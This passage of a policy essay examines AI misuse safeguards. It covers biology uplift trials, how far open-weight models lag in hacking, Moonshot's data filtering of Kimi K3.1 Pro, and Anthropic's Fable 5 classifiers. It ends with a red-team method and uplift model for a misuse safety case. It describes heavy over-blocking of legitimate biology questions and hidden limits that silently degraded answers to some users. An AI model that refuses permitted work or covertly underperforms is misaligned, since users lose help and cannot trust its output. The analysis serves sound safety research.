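Critics of premise 1 argue that a lack of hands-on skill stops novices from making biological weapons, and that a chatbot can't supply that skill. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it. Those who had models also became less convinced that the models were useful as the weeks passed. The trial also left out two of the hardest parts of a real project, obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

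However, the trial also suggests that people overestimate this barrier. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the novices without a model learned to do it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave people the wrong sequences and reagents. Better models could correct such errors even if users' hands-on skills didn't improve.

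The objection also barely applies to people who already have laboratory skills. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. Scientists in those programmes would benefit mainly from better design and planning, which is where Mythos 5 helped most in the exercises. METR wants researchers to start developing trials for experts now, although experts will be harder to recruit and success will be harder to define.

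Another objection is that tests exaggerate how useful models are in practice. The two novice studies give this objection good support. With models from about the same period, novices were more than four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but in the laboratory the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times and might have been zero.

The usual reply is that a trial can also underestimate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, although within the trial, people who used them more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. A better reply is that the trial began with o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old, so its result offers little reassurance about Mythos 5. Running such trials about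 twice a year, as METR proposes, would settle more than further argument about the old one.

The last objection is that developers evaluate their own models. They choose the tests, recruit the experts and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold they set themselves. The threat reports are even harder to check, since Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents in its five cases. A company can also benefit from frightening stories, because they advertise how powerful its models are.

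But a company that wants to sell a model also has a reason to play down its dangers. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that models automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk, but METR reviewed that section and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion. Although the section was not about biological weapons, it shows that a developer's assessment can be too reassuring. Blocking nearly all biology questions on Fable 5 would also have been a costly marketing tactic, because it drove away scientists who might have paid to use the model.

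Outside evidence is more useful than guesses about developers' motives. Both novice studies came from outside the companies whose models they tested. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The trial's result was less alarming than experts had predicted. Surveys are less informative. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. These are informed opinions, but many of the experts may have been relying on the developers' own reports.

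Outsiders could judge the developers' claims about biology much better if they saw the unpublished evidence. METR's review is a useful precedent because Anthropic shared non-public material with METR, which still published its disagreement.

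## Whether safeguards matter when other models are available

When Claude refused requests from one of the biology platforms that Anthropic investigated, a competitor's model answered them instead. This directly challenges premise 2, that malicious users cannot readily get the same help elsewhere. If they can, blocking them does not protect the public. They may have a search engine, a rival company's model, or a model they can download and run themselves. They need only one of these to be good enough, so what they can get depends on the least protected source. The people most determined to do harm are also the most willing to look for that source. If the objection is right, safeguards mainly burden honest customers and send dishonest ones to sources that nobody monitors.

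Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1 in the same month of 2025 that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against chemical and biological weapons. By July, R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but Anthropic had no control over how dangerous it was.

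### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with everything else available to them. It can be much smaller than the uplift the model gives over having no model.

Suppose that of 1,000 people trying to break into company networks, 20 would succeed with only a search engine, 50 with the best downloadable model, and 80 with a stronger hosted model that had no safeguards. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would prevent 30 break-ins, rather than 60, because the attackers would switch to the downloadable model instead of a search engine. In general, a safeguard can prevent at most *N*(*h* − *a*) successful attacks, where *N* is the number of attackers, *h* is their chance of success with the unsafeguarded hosted model, and *a* is their chance with the best alternative. This limit is zero when the best alternative is as useful to attackers as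 the hosted model.

The two novice studies in biology compared models against ordinary internet access, so they give some idea of how well a search engine can replace a model. Search was a poor substitute for a mid-2025 model in planning and analysis, but perhaps a fairly good one in hands-on work.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single developer, but it can mislead when every developer uses it. Each could conclude that its own safeguards achieve nothing because the others' models are available. If they all then removed their safeguards, attackers would have far more help.

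### How far behind open-weight models are

Rival hosted models usually have safeguards too, so the most serious alternative is an open-weight model. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, researchers find the earliest hosted model that performed as well as a new open-weight model and count the time between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag in the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores on an index of general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model on that index, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind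 the best hosted models. A few days later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported new results for hacking.

| Date of measurement | Ability compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
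| 3 December 2026 | General capability (Raschka) | 93 days |
| 8 December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to K3.1 Pro's weights |

How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones depends on the task. In July, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old hosted model on short exercises that each tested one hacking skill. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months old. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so these results don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology.

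The lag also changes over time. Mozilla estimates that closed models can currently complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months (log₂(1.74) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5)). But one unusually good closed model could widen the gap again, and Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger models they haven't released.

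Moonshot's models show how quickly an answer to this question can go out of date. In July, a joint British and American evaluation gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST, the US standards agency, noted that K3's score was less certain than the others because it came from a single set of 41 tasks. By December, K3's successor had matched Claude Mythos 5.

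*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small simulated company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 was far ahead. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

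Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's tests. So from roughly June to November, Fable 5's cyber classifiers blocked access to a capability that no open-weight model had matched. Since then, anyone they block has been able to download a comparable model. Premise 2 was therefore true for this kind of attack in the summer, but no longer true by the end of the year.

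### What happens to safeguards when the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, even if the developer released those too. The developer can't cut off their access by closing an account, because running a downloaded model doesn't require one. If the developer finds a weakness and releases a fixed version, people can keep using the old one. Companies that sell access to open-weight models can add their own filters, but an attacker can choose a company that doesn't, or run the model privately.

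A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but further training can remove them, even by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes. Unlike users of a hosted model, people who have the weights can also study the model's internal workings while they plan an attack, an advantage that the AI Security Institute points out.

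In practice, a model may have few refusals to remove. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking exercises, but the refusals barely slowed the testers, and K3.1 Pro refused none of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), criminals already use modified open-weight image generators more than any other tool to make AI-generated sexual abuse images of children.

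### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still control what the model learns before release. Moonshot AI tried this with K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and released for download in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at hacking as this training progressed. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. To measure the effect, it tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, allowing three attempts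 at each.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (never released) | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57.2-percentage-point improvement over K3. An attacker with a hundred flaws to exploit would succeed with about 81 instead of 90, which would hardly deter them. The figures come from Moonshot's own test, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the unreleased version. However, AISI's finding that the filtered model matched Mythos 5 is good independent evidence that it remained very capable.

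The effect was probably small partly because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix a bug has learned much of what it needs to exploit one, and Moonshot could not remove that skill without ruining a product it sells to programmers. The company also started late, after K3's pre-training was complete. The unfiltered model solves nine in ten of the test's tasks, so the test may be too easy to reveal a difference that would matter on harder ones.

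Moonshot defended the release by arguing about marginal risk. It said it did not want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. The fairer comparison is with other downloadable models, because an attacker can't get the full ability of a hosted model whose safeguards work. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's test, which suggests that K3.1 Pro added little, but on AISI's simulated networks K3.1 Pro reached a level no open-weight model had reached before. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It does, but that doesn't reduce the help attackers get.

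### Tamper resistance

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives removal attempts by someone who has the model's weights. No safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, since an attacker with enough money could train a new model from scratch. The practical aim is to make removal too expensive for most attackers.

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more encouraging than the case of K3.1 Pro, because their filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing biology knowledge. However, those attempts used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The result is therefore good evidence that filtering can withstand an attacker with a modest budget, but weak evidence that it can withstand a state laboratory. A filtered model can also still use information that someone gives it, so filtering protects least where the missing documents are easy to find.

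Filtering training data may work better for biology than for hacking. A virologist's specialised knowledge comes from a fairly distinct set of documents, which a developer can remove while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. No similarly distinct set of documents covers hacking. Bengio and colleagues write that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They also warn that developers can't be sure of finding all the harmful material in a very large dataset, and they consider methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature.

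Filtering is worth doing before an open release, especially for biology, but K3.1 Pro suggests that it can't replace the controls on a hosted model. A developer should test what the filtered model can still do, and be prepared to keep the weights private if it can do too much.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Supporters of safeguards reply that the lead gives people time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Members of Project Glasswing, for example, got Claude Mythos Preview about seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Any flaw they repaired in that time is useless to someone who downloads K3.1 Pro today.

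This is a good argument for temporary safeguards on hacking, but it depends on defenders using the time. If a hospital takes a year to install a patch and the lead is five months, the hospital is exposed for seven months. Many organisations also had no access to the restricted models and had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws. The lead has shortened since 2025, and AISI says a downloadable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted models in 2027, according to Martin.

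A delay of a few months helps defenders much less in biology than in computer security. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, but new vaccines and laws on DNA screening take far longer. Delay still helps in biology, because it is better for an attack to happen later, or never, than now.

The lead may also depend partly on safeguards. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, copying from hosted models is helping open-weight developers catch up, and measures against copying could make the lead last longer. The accusation does not establish how much the copying contributed.

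A second reply is that safeguards matter most for abilities that no other model has. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through AISI's hardest simulated network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did. No downloadable model has that ability yet, so attackers blocked by the safeguards on those two models can't easily get it elsewhere. On this view, developers should concentrate their strictest safeguards on new abilities and loosen them as the alternatives improve, which would also spare honest users many needless refusals.

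It is hard for a developer to know which abilities are unique to its model. It can test the model against a rival's on a few dozen tasks, but an attacker may want help with something nobody thought to test. The reply also does little to justify safeguards on older models, which the attackers in Anthropic's September report used. The case for those safeguards has to rest on something else, such as the trouble of switching models. Some people do seem to find other models a poor replacement. The operator of the biology platform already had a competitor's model but still returned to Claude within days of the ban.

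## Why developers restrict uses instead of withholding the model

If a model could give criminals help they can't get elsewhere, its developer has alternatives to building classifiers. It could keep the model to itself, release it later, train the dangerous ability out, or leave the problem to software maintainers, vaccine makers and the police. Premise 3 is that restricting particular uses is better than any of these. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 withheld one model and, nine weeks later, released another of the same class with safeguards.

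### Cures, patches and weapons

Honest and malicious users often want the same help, and every option has to deal with this. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A model that refused to discuss growing pathogens or purifying toxins would have been useless for both. Sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by describing dangerous work as ordinary research.

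The search for software flaws is dual-use in the same way. Defenders and attackers do identical work until they find a flaw. Then defenders write a patch and attackers write an exploit, though defenders sometimes write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first, which is a good reason to let defenders use a hacking model before anyone else.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

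Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced it would not make the model generally available. Only the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing got access, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

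According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company withheld the model from the public mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic thought the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though the company was far from certain. So a danger in one subject kept the public from using the model for any other. Anthropic noted that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision, so a company following the same rules could have released the model.

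By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools this strong. It also wrote that a general release would require highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone one week later.

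Anthropic can't have invented the missing safeguards in seven days. It had been working on them for months, and it reports that it doubled the number of people on the problem in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It most likely settled for less than it had described on 2 June, when it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong, but they blocked a great deal of harmless work. The compromise was defensible, but Anthropic owes the public a fuller explanation of why it released the model a week after saying the safeguards didn't exist.

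Anthropic has said openly that the safeguards made the release possible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, who called the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 "the core of why we have been able to release Fable". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave the same reason for offering the latest Fable model to all users.

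### What the alternatives would cost

| Approach | Cost to honest users | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Never release the model | The whole model | Theft of the weights; similar models from other companies |
| Release it late | The whole model, until release | Whatever nobody has fixed by the release date |
| Remove the ability | The ability, even for vetted users, and often related skills | Attackers who restore the ability or supply the missing information |
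| Strengthen society's defences | Little directly, though someone has to pay | Anything not yet patched, screened for or vaccinated against |
| Punish offenders | Almost nothing | Harm done before an arrest; attackers whom the police can't reach |
| Restrict particular uses | Good answers in the restricted subjects | Requests that get past the safeguards |

Withholding a model from the public gives only limited protection, because the model can still be stolen. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such states were currently making this a priority.

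Other companies also catch up. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many of them to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level in hacking in five months. If Anthropic had withheld its model until December, the public would have gone without it for half a year, and attackers could still have downloaded a comparable one.

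A delay of a few months is a more serious alternative to safeguards. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months", and its improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Because Anthropic didn't wait, programmers could use the model during that time, except for the 18 days when it was offline. Biologists lost little from the early release, since they couldn't have asked Fable 5 their questions during a delay either. Honest users as a group were therefore better off, and the case for waiting depends on how much misuse the safeguards failed to stop.

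For any one subject, early release is better than waiting if

*b*(1 − *f*) > *h*(1 − *s*)

where *b* is the benefit that honest users would get during the delay if nothing were blocked, *f* is the share of it that they lose to blocking, *h* is the harm that misuse would do in that time without safeguards, and *s* is the share of the harm that safeguards prevent. For help with essays, *h* is close to zero, so the developer can release without blocking anything. For virology, *h* might be so large that stopping 99% of the harm is not enough, and the developer may have to block nearly every question to do better. Safeguards let the developer decide subject by subject, while withholding the model applies the decision for the most dangerous subject to all of them.

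But the same inequality can also support waiting. If the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody has a good estimate of *s*, going a few months without a new model is a small loss by comparison. Premise 3 is therefore a much stronger reason to reject permanent withholding than to reject a short delay for testing the safeguards.

Removing a model's hacking ability is a poor choice if the model is hosted. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, and most of the ability remained. A classifier can block hacking requests instead, and the developer can switch it off for a hospital's security team. Removal makes more sense for open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on classifiers.

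Stronger defences in society have an advantage over safeguards because they work regardless of which AI model, if any, contributed to the threat. A patched flaw stays patched whichever model the attacker uses, and a vaccine works against an epidemic that no AI helped to cause. But these defences can be slow to put in place. According to Anthropic, models now find software flaws faster than people can check, disclose and repair them. Safeguards can give defenders some of the time they need, so the two approaches complement each other.

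Punishing offenders is the option that interferes least with everyone else. It works fairly well against fraud, because most fraudsters want to stay free to spend the money, and the police can learn from the first victims. It is a weak deterrent to a foreign spy agency, a gang in a country that won't extradite its members, or someone who expects to die in the attack. Punishment also can't undo an epidemic, so protection against harms on that scale has to come mainly from prevention.

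### The commercial interest

Anthropic also makes money from releasing models. It charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, a price it described as less than half that of Mythos Preview. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It had already paid to train the model, and each month it withheld the model would have given rivals time to overtake it. Anthropic therefore had a strong financial reason to conclude that its safeguards were good enough, while the public would bear most of the harm if they weren't.

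The same commercial interest affects safeguards after release. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it said customers had complained about safeguards, as well as price and data retention. A customer notices a blocked request immediately and may take their business elsewhere, while a harmful request that gets through may draw no complaint until someone is hurt. Commercial pressure therefore pushes a company to reduce false positives much more than to catch more misuse.

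Anthropic has sometimes acted against this interest. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and it adopted a 30-day retention rule that it said carried real costs with customers. But these examples don't show that its judgement was sound in other cases. The best way to check is for outsiders to test both what the safeguards block and what they let through.

### The cost of blocking too much

Biologists bore most of the burden of Fable 5's early release, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. When a question was blocked, people using Anthropic's apps got an answer from Opus instead, but companies that called Fable 5 from their own software got a refusal unless their programmers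 had set up a fallback.

The August 2026 revision, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 can now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms, teach school biology and give clinicians more support. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The safeguards would therefore probably still block Fable 5 from helping to grow a virus for a live vaccine or isolate toxins from snake venom, which Anthropic used as examples of the benefits of dual-use research.

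In one test, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and Anthropic reports that nearly 50% of them worked, compared with the 10–15% typical today. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but scientists who haven't joined the verification programme can't use it for this kind of protein design.

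Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier in the August revision would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it has not published a measurement of how many harmful requests the revision newly let through. The 85% drop in fallbacks isn't enough to work out that number. If the old classifier had flagged 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, the new one would cut fallbacks by 85% whether it let through 850 harmless requests or 840 harmless requests and all 10 harmful ones.

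Anthropic also described the figure in August as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September as a reduction in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Neither description covers misuse that the safeguards miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has a section on how much harmful cyber activity the safeguards catch, but no equivalent for biology. The revision probably did little harm, because asking about a blood test is very different from asking how to make a weapon, but outsiders can't check this independently.

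Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity interruptions by about 60% but did not further reduce biology fallbacks. Anyone can now use it to look for flaws in source code, but Opus models still handle requests to break into a network as a test, write exploits, or search for flaws in compiled programs (software in the form a computer runs, without the code its programmers wrote). Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it. Its safeguards interrupt harmless work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than those on the weaker Opus 5. If this pattern continues, each more capable model will need better classifiers just to keep false alarms from rising.

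Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness to programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two have the same weights, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference. Opus 5, the next best model Anthropic could have sold, scored 52.3%, so programmers were still better off with the restricted Fable 5.1.

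### The hidden limits on AI development

In all these cases, users could see that a safeguard had intervened. At launch, however, Fable 5 also had limits, designed to be invisible, on helping people build frontier language models, for example by designing pre-training systems or the chips they run on. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic could make answers less useful by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal processing, or applying a small amount of extra training. The user would get no notice and no fallback. Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

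Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers, who might build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to enforce the ban against the people most willing to break it. This greatly broadens the idea of misuse to include work that attacks nobody, such as designing a faster chip.

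When Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on 11 June, it said it had hidden them so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It explained that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be much narrower. frb1 reproduces the statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

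Suppose a filter misses one prohibited request in ten. If users don't know they've been caught, they have no reason to reword the request, and the filter still misses one in ten. If they see each block and try up to five wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the results are independent. To bring that back down to 10%, the developer must cut the filter's miss rate to about 2% per request, which usually requires flagging more borderline requests, many of them harmless. This is why Anthropic warned that visible limits would mean more false positives until its classifiers improved.

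Researchers were still furious. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article by someone who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible safeguards on biology and hacking, even if they were annoying. But it called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned AI", and suggested that the real purpose of the hidden restriction was to protect Anthropic's lead. People replying to Anthropic's statement added that when they tested Fable 5, they couldn't tell whether a poor result was due to the model or a hidden restriction.

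The charge of self-interest is plausible. Even the revised system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading, and a rule against helping competitors is good for business whatever its effect on safety. But Anthropic disclosed the limits in a public document on the day of the launch, which makes a secret plan less likely. It had also published its concern about other developers' safeguards in February.

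Anthropic reversed the policy two days after the launch and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported that the policy had damaged the reputation of Anthropic, which prides itself on working closely with academics. Anthropic now visibly routes flagged requests to an Opus model, as it does in biology and hacking.

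Reversing the policy was right, even though it meant more false positives, because a hidden mistake does more damage than a visible one. Researchers who see a fallback can complain or use another model, but if they don't know about the restriction, they may spend a week looking for a bug that isn't there or publish a false result.

### Riskier releases and private gatekeepers

Some critics object that safeguards lead companies to release models they would otherwise have withheld, and that if the safeguards then fail, the public is worse off than if they had never existed. The first part of this argument fits Fable 5, since Anthropic says the safeguards made the release possible. It would therefore be misleading to credit the safeguards with preventing all the misuse they block, because without them the model would probably have stayed with a small group of partners and most of that misuse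 could not have happened.

Anthropic replies that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In its June statement, it argued that they made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. In its system card, however, it rated the catastrophic risk of new biological and chemical weapons from developing and deploying the model as low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. Withholding the model wouldn't have removed all of that risk, because the model could still have been stolen.

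As a precaution against releasing too early, the company also planned in April to try its new safeguards first on an Opus model, where a failure would do less harm than on a Mythos-class model. This is the right order. Still, the objection is a good reason to demand strong evidence that safeguards work before a release, because safeguards permit new risks as well as reducing old ones. The objection is much weaker once comparable models are available to everyone, since withholding one more then protects hardly anybody.

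The complaint that AI companies have become gatekeepers applies to withheld models too. Cybersecurity experts disagreed about the limited release of Mythos Preview, according to The Straits Times. Some praised Anthropic's caution, and others wanted many more researchers to have the model to use for defence. Willison, a software developer who later criticised the hidden limits, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI shared a similar model with hundreds of organisations and planned to add thousands more. So a security team's access to such a tool depended partly on which company had built it.

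Withholding a model gives its developer more power over who can use it and for what than safeguards do. In April, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and no one else had access. In June, anyone could use Fable 5 for most purposes, and Anthropic's choices mattered mainly in a few restricted subjects. People who worry about private gatekeepers should therefore usually prefer safeguards to withholding. But the hidden limits showed that a company can also restrict subjects in which it has a direct stake, and that users depend on the company to disclose those restrictions.

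Interconnects concludes that society needs open models that people can trust, modify and control. That would take the decision away from companies such as Anthropic, but the developer of an open-weight model also decides for everyone, and can't undo the release if the model turns out to be dangerous. Elected governments have a better claim to decide. Anthropic agrees that they should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a process could also limit what companies restrict, for example by requiring them to disclose every safeguard and let rejected applicants appeal.

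## How imperfect safeguards can reduce harm

Premise 4 is that imperfect safeguards still reduce harm enough to be worth using. Getting past a safeguard takes time and money, even for the people it most needs to stop, who may try hardest. Each failed attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice. Someone who spends three months extracting answers from a model has three months less for the rest of the attack. They may lose patience, run out of money or attract police attention.

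How much it helps to delay an attacker depends on how long the delay is and how badly the attacker needs the time. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that red-teaming could measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. A month later, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at AISI, proposed a method for relating the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, so it doesn't show how safe any real model is.

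### Measuring the delay

The imaginary developer offers a hosted assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on any new jailbreaks.

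To test the safeguards, specialists write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered, and a red team tries to get the answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester that plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

Bans are hard to test with a red team, because a tester who has lost an account can't look for more jailbreaks. So the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to the time they took. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to try.

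The measured delay will be longer than the real one if the testers are worse at evasion than real attackers, or don't try as hard. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. Shah and colleagues also propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

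### The uplift model

To turn a delay into an estimate of risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. It has these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts per year | Specialists in the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Specialists in the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | How common it is for an attacker to invest time *t* | Specialists in the threat |
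| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Specialists in the threat |
| *p*₁(*t*) | The same chance with the unsafeguarded version | Specialists, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per week with the unsafeguarded version | Specialists, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered | The red team |

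The risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the chance of success averaged over the different amounts of time that attackers invest. Without an AI assistant, this is

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and with the safeguarded assistant it is

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*₂(*t*) is the chance of success with safeguards in place. The uplift is the difference between the two:

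*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

The paper's printed formula for *R*₀ uses *p*₁, the curve for the unsafeguarded version. This must be a slip, because the paper defines *R*₀ as the risk when nobody has the assistant. The printed formula would also make the assistant's uplift negative whenever its safeguards delayed anyone.

Nobody has to estimate *p*₂ directly, because it follows from the red team's results:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

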